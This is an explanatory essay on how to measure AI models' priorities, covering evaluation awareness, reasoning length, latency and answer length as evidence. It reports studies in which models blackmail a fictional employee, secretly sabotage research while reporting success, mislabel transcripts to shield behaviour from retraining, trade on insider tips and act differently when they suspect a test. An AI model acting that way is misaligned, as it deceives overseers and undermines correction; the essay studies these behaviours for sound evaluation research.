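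A scenario with a desperate agent, a compromising secret and a deadline within hours also looks like a test written for an AI. To find out whether that suspicion affected the result, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model concluded that it was in an evaluation in 324 of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 107, and it reached no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it judged to be an evaluation and in 55.1 per cent of those it judged to be real.

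These results don't show that believing the situation was real caused the extra blackmail. The experimenters grouped the runs by what the model wrote about whether the situation was real, rather than assigning that belief at random as in a randomised trial. Whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have led it to blackmail.

All 500 runs started from the same prompt, so the differences between them began with random token choices. Suppose the model happens to begin its reasoning in the style of a thriller in 100 runs, and calls the situation real in 80 of these and an evaluation in 20. In the other 400 it begins soberly, and calls the situation real in 20 and an evaluation in 380. If it blackmails Kyle in 70 per cent of the thriller runs and 2.5 per cent of the sober ones, whatever its verdict, blackmail would occur in about 56 per cent of the "real" runs and 6 per cent of the "evaluation"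 runs. These invented numbers nearly reproduce Anthropic's result, although the verdict has no effect on blackmail in this example.

The statement may also not accurately reflect what the model was responding to. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions, and therefore treats its own conclusions about the 500 runs as uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models wrote with an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations. Across individual prompts, the correlation between this signal and the model's statements about being tested never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't detected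 the test.

Anthropic's own data allow a better comparison. Without the notice about evaluations, Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86 or 96 per cent of runs, depending on the version of the story. With the notice, the rate was at most 30 per cent, even if every run without a verdict is counted as blackmail. The experimenters controlled whether the notice appeared, so it must have caused most of this fall. Raising the possibility of a test probably made the model behave better, though the notice also gave it something else to think about before acting.

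In a different scenario, suspicion and misconduct were not related in the same way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove another model's capacity for introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting success. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show a difference, but the results don't support the idea that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

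### Serious tasks look like tests

High stakes can themselves cause suspicion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a fake-looking file, from suspicion caused by the task. The team improved the environment until Claude models could barely tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned unusual sensitivity and high stakes. A more realistic environment would not solve this, because few people currently give models such tasks outside a test.

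An experiment that raises the stakes may therefore also raise suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues found this in the Claude 4.5 models, where a goal conflict or a threat raised the odds that a model would mention a test by a factor of up to about two. If suspicion makes a model behave better, the conflict's true effect on misconduct is larger than the measured one. If suspicion instead makes the model play along with a dramatic story, the true effect is smaller.

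Suspicion doesn't always affect behaviour. In the study by Souly and colleagues, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was generally less sure that the situation was real when the research threatened to replace it, but the threat didn't change how often it refused to help. Its refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested.

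Developers have reported that recent models more often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic published only partial results from its blackmail tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, according to the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) quoted by Willison (2025). In later system cards, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, and that Mythos 5 did not always voice them. The company has also begun to look for these suspicions inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that, by this measure, the thought of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

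A rising rate does not show how much behaviour changes, or in which direction. cheema mainly complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of either. Anthropic tried to measure the effect in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. That model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, mainly going along with harmful instructions. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be one of the ways the model recognises harmful requests, in which case suppressing the thought would make it less alert to such requests in any setting.

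The simplest alternative to sorting runs by what the model says is to add a test cue to some prompts and not others. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, starting some prompts with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cue reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, a roughly sevenfold drop in the odds, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task with an unusually blunt cue, but it shows that two versions of the same model can differ greatly in how much a test cue affects them.

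Even a clean result of this kind doesn't show why a model responds to the cue. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has accidentally learned to behave differently on text that looks like a test from one that does so to serve different objectives in different settings. The two can behave identically when tested, so no number of similar tests would tell them apart.

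### Changing the consequence without changing the drama

Another way to deal with suspicion is to keep it constant. Lynch and colleagues did this in an experiment where a model labeled transcripts. In each of 18 transcripts, an AI refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons, such as an objection to mass surveillance. The model had to say whether the AI had complied, and the right answer was always no.

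The researchers changed only how developers would use the labels. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour, so an honest label would help remove the refusals. In the reversed version, they would instead train future models out of the behaviour in transcripts labelled "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time in the standard version and 3.3 per cent in the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6 and 16.7 per cent.

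Both versions describe the same training pipeline and are about equally dramatic, so a general suspicion of being tested can't easily explain the difference. The experiment also sets accurate labelling against protecting a kind of behaviour, as a test of a dominant priority should. In the standard version, most labels protected the refusals at the expense of accuracy. Even when it could decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases, so the forced choice between two labels is a less likely explanation.

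This conflicts with the small effect of consequences that Järviniemi and colleagues found, but their settings often left the model to work out the consequence, while the label experiment stated it in one plain sentence. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. In the standard version, four models from other companies had error rates between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent. The result shows that a stated consequence can determine what some models do when it affects something they tend to protect, but not that models in general track consequences.

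### How much a change of name can do

A change in behaviour between a low-stakes story and a high-stakes one means little unless it is larger than the change an irrelevant edit would produce. An insider-trading scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gives an idea of how much an irrelevant edit can matter. In it, a model manages investments for a struggling firm and receives a tip about a secret merger, along with a reminder that management disapproves of trading on such information. In the original experiments, the pressure on the model and the risk of getting caught both affected how often it broke the law.

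Other researchers later wrote 36 variations that kept the dilemma but changed names, punctuation or phrasing, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models consistently refused to trade on the tip. The other four models were very unstable, and three of them went from never breaking the law under one wording to doing so in 70 to 88 per cent of runs under another. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the name of the firm was enough:

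| Name of the firm | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs each, random token sampling would move these figures by only a few points. Changing the name from Meridian to Phoenix multiplies the odds of insider trading by ten. If an experimenter had used one name in the low-stakes story and the other in the high-stakes story, the difference in names alone could have looked like a very large effect of stakes.

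The four rates have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the difference between two stories with randomly chosen names would have a standard deviation of about 30. An effect of stakes would have to be roughly 60 points to stand out clearly from this noise, however many times the experimenter ran the two stories. With nine names at each level of stakes, an effect of 20 points would be enough. Using the same names at both levels would also remove some of the noise. This calculation covers only names, and in the four unstable models, changes to the overall wording tended to have larger effects.

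The consistent refusals by the Claude and OpenAI models don't show that they would be steady elsewhere. If a model never trades on the tip, neither a name nor the stakes can lower its rate. The published wording also produced more insider trading than the variations did on average. The models may have learned from text about the original study, or the original may contain a cue that the rewrites removed. We would also expect this pattern if the designers had chosen the wording because it produced violations, which would be another case of circular analysis.

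### People also behave differently when watched

It would be unfair to dismiss a model's good behaviour merely because the model suspected a test. Most people drive more carefully behind a police car, but we don't conclude that their care is fake or that driving tests are useless. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed, but allows it to mention that it suspects a test. A model could have this consistency, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, while recognising every test it takes.

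A driving test shows what someone can do and how they drive in front of an examiner. Similarly, an agent that behaves well in an obvious test shows only how it behaves when it may be under observation. If it behaves differently elsewhere, its dominant priority depends on the setting. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task matters less if the model will meet the same tasks in real use, because it will be suspicious there too. This reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous tasks that models rarely or never meet outside a test.

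Models also allow an experiment that is difficult with people. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times and decide at random which runs have high stakes and which include a sentence about a test. With S equal to 1 when the stakes are high and T equal to 1 when the prompt mentions a test, a regression can estimate

log odds of misconduct = *b* + *s*S + *t*T + *u*ST

Here *s* is the effect of high stakes without the sentence, *t* is the effect of the sentence when the stakes are low, and *u* is how much the sentence changes the effect of the stakes. Any suspicion that high stakes cause remains in this design, so *s* may include some of its effect. But *t* and *u* show how much suspicion could matter. If bluntly announcing a test barely changes what a model does, as with Fable 5.1, a vaguer suspicion is unlikely to explain a large effect of stakes. If the announcement removes most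 of the misconduct, as with Fable 5.2, suspicion could explain much of the difference between the low-stakes and high-stakes runs.

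## Response time and the length of reasoning

Staging a conflict that forces an agent to choose takes a lot of work, whereas anyone can time an answer. In the example of the drug question, the nurse's answer took four seconds longer than the answer for the quiz. But much of a delay may have nothing to do with how the model handled the question. The wall-clock latency of a request is roughly

latency = queueing + prompt processing + (number of tokens × time per token)

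The tokens include the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. If the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, a two-second wait in a queue adds as much time as 100 tokens of reasoning. The nurse's four extra seconds could therefore come from 200 more tokens, 100 more tokens and a two-second wait, or a four-second wait alone.

### What else the clock measures

Some of the methods providers use to speed up their systems, such as caching, make response time depend on the text of the prompt. When many requests begin with the same words, the provider can save the results of processing those words and reuse them, so the response starts sooner than it would for a new prompt. The saved results can usually be reused only up to the first difference between two prompts. Adding a sentence about a nurse at the top of a long prompt would force the system to process everything after it again, while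 adding the same sentence at the end would take almost no extra time.

Another method, speculative decoding, makes predictable text arrive faster. As Carlini and Nasr (2024) explain in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The system keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, then starts a new draft from there.

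Suppose the small model drafts four tokens per round, the large model adds one of its own after the last token it accepts, and each drafted token has a probability *a* of matching. The average number of tokens gained per round is then

1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴

This is 4.1 if *a* is 0.9, but 1.9 if *a* is 0.5. If each round takes 40 milliseconds, a predictable answer of 300 tokens takes 2.9 seconds and an unpredictable one of the same length takes 6.2 seconds. A stock warning to consult a pharmacist might arrive quickly just because it is familiar. Carlini and Nasr could often tell from timing alone whether someone was asking an open-source system for medical advice or for help with code.

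Providers also change their hardware and software without notice. *Late but Valuable* (2026), which compared different thinking settings of Claude Haiku 5.5, acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of higher effort from any change in the provider's service between the study's two periods of data collection. Sending low-stakes and high-stakes prompts in random order would spread such changes evenly over both. Counting tokens instead of measuring time avoids most of the problem.

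People still read a delay as a sign of thought. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which Felicia Tan and Oded Nov had 240 people work with a chatbot that answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, although the model was the same. The nurse could easily make the same mistake and trust an answer more because a busy server delayed it.

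### Harder problems get longer reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning length carries information comes from comparisons with people. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on its effort. The models used more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer, and the grid puzzles took people the most time and models the most tokens. An earlier preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reported the same pattern for four types of problem.

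*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the figures for the main model, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the correlation between the model's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, so one accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. Between types the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven averages.

Difficulty also predicts length in research that doesn't measure human response times. *GIM* (2026), a set of test questions for comparing models, reports that each equal step in a question's difficulty multiplied the number of tokens by about the same factor in essentially every model.

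Longer questions take longer to read, which can by itself create a correlation between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning. Arthur (2026) corrected for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a study of educated guesses. Each of 160 problems gave the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two explanations fitted better. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with someone having to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with the 120 participants' response times. After Arthur removed the effect of problem length, the length of reasoning in seven models still had correlations of between 0.23 and 0.55 with people's times.

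Arthur chose these problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are, unlike that of a logic puzzle with a tricky arrangement of "some" and "not". The models also tended to fail where people did. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. That difference could be due to chance, so some of the match may come from ordinary text generation.

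### Choices with no correct answer

Most of these problems have a right answer, but conflicts between priorities often don't. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, therefore studied a matter of judgement. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in their slurs, topic, likes, replies, and the user's apparent race and gender.

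A racist slur usually settles the choice between two posts if only one contains it. When both contained the same slur, which removed this main cue, people took 31 per cent longer than in the other cases, and the models wrote between 51 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306 per cent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning tokens.

This resembles the finding that people are slow to choose between two colours they like about equally. Long reasoning indicates that a choice is close, not necessarily that it is important. People took 69 per cent longer when neither post contained a slur than when one post was racist and the other had no slur, and the models used 109 to 1,009 per cent more tokens. If length had tracked how harmful the content was, the pairs with a racist post should have received more reasoning.

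Written summaries of Gemini's reasoning fit this account. Davidson's team of raters read 200 of them, half from pairs with the same slur. The topic appeared in 95 per cent of the same-slur summaries and 78 per cent of the others, and likes and replies also appeared more often in the same-slur summaries. In one case, Gemini treated a larger number of likes as a sign of greater potential harm. The reasoning was thus longer when the usual cue, a difference in slurs, could not decide the choice, but only the choices themselves could show which consideration decided it instead.

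How closely the models matched people depended on how many decisions Davidson averaged before comparing them:

| How Davidson grouped the decisions | Groups | Correlation between tokens and people's times | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | none | 0.15–0.19 | 0.26 |
| By slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
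| By slurs alone | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

The limits show how well any measure could do given the noise in people's times. A person may be tired, distracted or a slow reader, and the features Davidson varied explained only 6.6 per cent of the variation in individual response times. Averaging many decisions of the same kind cancels most of this noise. When Davidson put the pairs into random groups of the same size, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so averaging alone doesn't create the match.

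A single response is therefore a very poor guide. Suppose we take two decisions at random and guess that people took longer over the one where the model wrote more. If the logarithms of both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.17 makes this guess right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If we instead compare the averages for two kinds of decision, with a correlation of 0.9, the guess is right 86 per cent of the time. Someone who collected hundreds of the model's answers to questions about doses and hundreds about side effects could learn which kind it finds harder, but they would learn almost nothing from the length of its reasoning for one nurse.

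Some of the noise comes from the models. In Arthur's study, averaging GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning length over 25 runs, sampled with more randomness, raised its correlation with people's response times from 0.41 to 0.55. The correlation took 19 runs to settle.

Averages can also obscure how reasoning length changed. In five of the six models Davidson studied, token counts clustered around two values, one for brief reasoning and one for extended reasoning. If a stakes prompt raised the average, the model might have reasoned a little longer every time or switched from brief to extended reasoning slightly more often.

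Davidson suggests using reasoning length to decide which posts a human moderator should check. A model made the same choice as the person 51 to 63 per cent of the time on the fifth of pairs where it wrote the most, compared with 75 to 95 per cent where it wrote the least. This use makes sense because a moderator only needs to know that a case is difficult, not why.

### An association test for reasoning models

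Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to use token counts. They told a model always to link men with career and women with family, then asked it to sort a name such as "Steve". In the other condition, they reversed the pairing. The instruction determined the right answer both times, so any difference in reasoning had to come from the pairing. In their illustration, sorting "Steve" takes 64 reasoning tokens with the usual pairing and 192 with the reversed one.

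Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, with 20 wordings of the request, on five models. In most of the tests, four of the models used more tokens for pairings that clash with common associations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests on race and gender, although it behaved like the others in three tests on less sensitive topics. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably led it to flag or reject the sensitive associations.

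If this explanation is right, four models reasoned longer when a pairing was unfamiliar, while Claude reasoned longer when a pairing was familiar but offensive. A researcher who assumed that more tokens always meant a weaker association would have concluded that Claude held the reverse of the usual stereotypes. The human test is ambiguous in the same way, because caution can also slow people's responses.

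The token counts were also imprecise. All 12,920 counts for OpenAI's o3-mini were multiples of 64, which suggests that the provider rounds up. If so, true counts of 24 and 64 would both appear as 64, but 65 would appear as 128. Davidson found the same pattern in OpenAI's o3. Lee and Lai's differences were large enough for rounding not to matter much, but it could hide a ten-token effect on a short piece of reasoning or make it look several times too big. For Claude, the provider reported only the total output. That was a good enough measure of reasoning length when the answer was one or two tokens long, but with a full reply to a nurse, the total would also depend on the length of the reply.

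### What the effort setting changes

A correlation with difficulty doesn't show that the extra tokens help the model answer correctly. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested this on six of de Varda's tasks by changing how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned. They removed the reasoning entirely in one condition, and accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if the tokens reflected human-like effort, accuracy should have risen with more tokens and fallen with fewer.

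Hu and Wang tested the effort setting in the same model and a smaller relative. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost identical at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that the setting limits the length of the reasoning and that training determines how much of that limit the model uses. They also found that the match with human times stayed almost the same across settings, with average values of 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562. But if the setting barely changes the reasoning, the match could hardly have changed either, so this result is weaker evidence of a stable similarity than it appears.

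Other models respond to the setting much more:

- *Length.* *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) found that o3-mini's average reasoning grew from 453 to 2,237 tokens as the effort rose. The makers of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) built this response in by penalising tokens more heavily at low effort during training.
- *Accuracy.* In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 percentage points on problems about what is in front of or behind what when it went from no reasoning to low effort.
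- *Whether the model reasons at all.* *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to one model at several settings. The share of answers with any visible reasoning rose from 0 to 21.8 per cent, but the choices were no more or less concentrated on one option.

Vankov's result may be partly due to easy tasks, since extra reasoning can't improve answers that are already right. But more reasoning doesn't always help even where there is room for improvement. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) raised the reasoning limit for several models and measured how easily misleading framings swayed them. Only Claude reasoned longer under the higher limit, and no model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. Because a higher limit doesn't always lengthen reasoning, experiments should report how many tokens the model used.

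More reasoning can also change what a model prioritizes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models 285 prompts in which protecting a particular subject could conflict with the better overall outcome. Several models put the subject first less often at higher reasoning effort, though one changed little and another put the subject first more often between two of its settings. So if the nurse's prompt makes a model reason for longer, the extra reasoning might change the model's priority as well as reflect it. An experimenter could check this by fixing the amount of reasoning and seeing whether the stakes still change the choice.

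### Longer reasoning on failed attempts

People and models can agree on which problems are hard and still respond to difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda's study to compare successful and failed attempts. On the grid puzzles, the models' reasoning was typically about twice as long when they failed. This is partly because harder puzzles lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spent about 27 per cent longer when they succeeded, while the models still tended to write more when they failed.

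The human pattern probably occurs because some people give up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models hedged more, with words such as "wait" and "hmm", in failed attempts than in successful ones of the same length.

The contrast varied by task. On intuitive reasoning the results pointed in the same direction, but the human difference could be chance. When Wang analysed problems about relations between things separately, both people and models took longer on the ones they solved, though each model made only five to eight errors. Wang also had only one attempt per model at each problem, so the data can't show that a model writes more when it fails a problem than when it solves the same one. The model might write more and fail because that problem is unusually hard for it.

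Related evidence is similar but weaker. *How AI agents search* reports that correct answers usually had shorter search records, although the effects were small and some agents didn't show them. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. The models wrote at least as much reasoning on these as on questions they could answer, even though they needed at most about a quarter of it to notice that something was missing. People spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

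In the nurse's case, a longer delay could mean that the model was checking the dose carefully or struggling with the question. As with people, accuracy helps to tell these apart. More correct answers would suggest care, while more mistakes would suggest that the extra sentence had made the task harder.

### Length as a learned habit

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the length of models' reasoning correlates with human response times because developers trained the models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions. The models may reproduce that pattern without responding to the difficulty itself. As evidence, the researchers note that GPT-OSS-120B used similar numbers of tokens to add one-digit and two-digit numbers, whereas people took longer to add two-digit numbers.

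Hu and Wang reply with a finer comparison, testing whether models write more when arithmetic involves subtraction, carrying, an extra number or an extra digit. Models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is compatible with Vankov's finding, because a difference can be in the right direction and still be small. The 48 comparisons are the same 16 repeated at three effort settings that barely changed the length, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent comparisons would.

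Imitation can't easily explain all of the match with human times. Many reasoning models also learn by trying problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, so they can learn how much reasoning is useful. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to copy other models' reasoning had an average correlation with human times of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. If the match were only a copied pattern of lengths, copying should have preserved it. Davidson's posts are also unlike the maths and coding problems used for such rewards, and all the pairs were of similar length.

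Training nevertheless strongly affects the length of reasoning. In *e1* (2025), a large penalty for length during training kept a model's average below 2,000 tokens on every dataset. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with such a penalty, and the models' average reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 243, although the questions were no easier than before.

Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons, but points out that the length of their reasoning would still show which cases are difficult. That is a good reply for someone sorting posts for review, but it doesn't help someone studying a model's priorities, because the trained habit could still explain the extra length.

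### Reasoning that leaves things out

Some providers show a model's written reasoning or a summary of it, but this may not reveal the reason for a long delay. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test counts that reasoning as unfaithful. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that written reasoning can influence an answer even when the model doesn't report that influence.

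*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) defends written reasoning against part of this criticism. When the researchers allowed more computation, models mentioned the hint far more often, in up to 90 per cent of cases in some settings. A hint that a model never mentioned could also affect its answer through the reasoning it wrote. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had been labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. The patient may therefore have affected a model's answer even if its reasoning doesn't mention the patient.

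People also give wrong accounts of their own reasons, but that doesn't make a model's account of its reasoning better evidence. Jessica (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, sets out and questions the argument that it is therefore unfair to demand more of a machine's account than of a person's. If a nurse and a model are both unreliable about why they hesitated, we should test both explanations against what they do.

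De Varda and colleagues, replying to critics in *PNAS*, argued that the length of a model's reasoning can be informative even when its content isn't, and Davidson takes the same view. A student's working may be full of errors and omissions, but a difficult problem will still tend to fill more pages. De Varda has observed that models often produce mistakes or nonsense in their reasoning before reaching a correct answer, and suspects that the real computation doesn't take place in words.

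Length can't show what kind of computation took place, either. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo point out in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) that a model might run the same process for more steps or follow a different internal path. They tracked the path that models' internal states took from token to token. Longer paths are almost always less direct, and this made the paths on harder problems appear to wander more. After they corrected for length, the paths on harder problems were more direct than those on easier ones. A comparison of low and high stakes needs the same correction if the stakes change how much the model writes.

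### Making the same question more important

None of these studies changes the stakes while keeping both the difficulty and the instructions about reasoning fixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues come closest, and their experiment on people does this well. Participants earned different numbers of points, and so slightly different bonuses, for the same questions. They took about 13 per cent longer on questions worth many points than on questions with no stated value (plausible range 1 to 26 per cent). They were also probably a little more accurate on questions worth many points than on those worth few. We would expect this if people gather more evidence when an error matters more.

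The researchers also gave the models a prompt that called the task very important. With this prompt, three small models without the special training used an average of 160 more reasoning tokens on answerable questions and 293 more on unanswerable ones than with the ordinary prompt. But the prompt also told the models to "reason about the answer in detail" and to check whether the question made sense, while the ordinary prompt told them to stop reasoning as soon as they could. The models might therefore have written just as much more without any mention of importance. The prompt did suit the main aim of Tsvilodub and colleagues, which was to find out whether models could still reason at length when asked.

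Training changed the size of the effect, so the number of added tokens is not a reliable measure of how much a model cares about a task. On unanswerable questions, the important-sounding prompt added 354 tokens in models that had learned to stop once they noticed missing information, but only 103 in models that had learned under a simple penalty for length.

Small edits can also change the length of reasoning, much as changing only the firm's name affected insider trading. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one option was marked as the default, possibly because it reasoned about whether to accept the default.

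A cleaner experiment would change only the stated gain or loss. If token counts varied as much as o3's did across Davidson's pairs, the experiment would need roughly 850 answers at each level of stakes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase, though repeating the same questions at both levels should reduce that number. Including easy and hard versions of each question would show whether higher stakes lengthen the reasoning on every question or only where the model might otherwise make a mistake. Longer reasoning only where mistakes are likely would look more like care, because extra checking is of little use on a question the model always gets right.

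## The length of the answer

Providers often hide a model's reasoning, but anyone can count the words in the visible answer. In several experiments, longer answers were more often wrong, so the nurse's answer may not have been more careful just because it was twice as long as the quiz answer.

### Whether longer answers are more often wrong

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on more than 11,000 factual questions. The models' *hallucinations*, or fluent but false answers, tended to be longer and to vary more in length. The researchers then compared length with methods designed to detect hallucinations. The table shows how often each signal would pick out the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

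| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Average length of ten answers | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 75.1% | 61.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Perplexity | 78.4% | 63.5% |

Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions. Average length came within about five points of semantic entropy in both models and clearly beat perplexity in Mistral.

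These figures compare answers to different questions, and harder questions could lead to both longer answers and more errors, as with the grid puzzles. The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations. The prompt asked for concise answers, so a correct one might be a single name, while a refusal usually takes a full sentence. Some of the link between length and error could come from models declining to answer, which might be the safe choice in the nurse's case.

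The marking method can also create such a link. Many earlier tests of hallucination detectors marked an answer by how many words it shared with a short reference answer. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently failed these tests, even when they were accurate. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts, the apparent success of detection on one set of questions rose from 85 to 96 per cent. The figures in the table avoid this problem because another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

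Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested whether users could treat a long answer as a sign of confidence, and found almost no link between length and correctness. They gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first alone and then with a report of relevant evidence. Without the report, correct answers had a median length of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256. On the scale used above, guessing that the longer answer was correct would succeed 52 per cent of the time. With the report, the medians were 660 and 668, and the guess would be no better than chance.

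Farajiamiri and colleagues also compared answers across questions and pooled all 34 models, so opposite tendencies could have cancelled out. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which measured the energy used in thanking a chatbot, found that larger models tend to write longer replies. If larger models are also more accurate, this would make correct answers longer on average, even if each model wrote more when it was wrong.

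### Comparing answers to the same question

In mathematics, the link between length and error is stronger. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that incorrect responses were longer in nearly all the models they tested on six sets of problems. Responses of more than 10,000 tokens were especially likely to be wrong. The pattern also appeared among complete responses, so the length limit doesn't fully explain it. But the lengths include the models' reasoning, and the comparison again mixes easy and hard problems. Difficulty probably explains part of the link, since *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often on problems with longer reference solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

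To remove the effect of difficulty, *ShorterBetter* (2025) gave two small reasoning models ten attempts at each of 150 problems and kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On the same problem, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones in one model and 5,910 tokens longer in the other. But in *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult Korean questions, most models showed no detectable difference in length, and GPT-5 wrote more when it was right (8,807 tokens) than when it was wrong (5,532).

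*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of longer and shorter visible answers to the same question. A simulated user gave 15 models each task in pieces, over several messages. The researchers ran ten conversations for each model and task, and sorted them by the average length of the model's responses. The table gives average scores out of 100.

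| Task | Shortest fifth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 56.1 |
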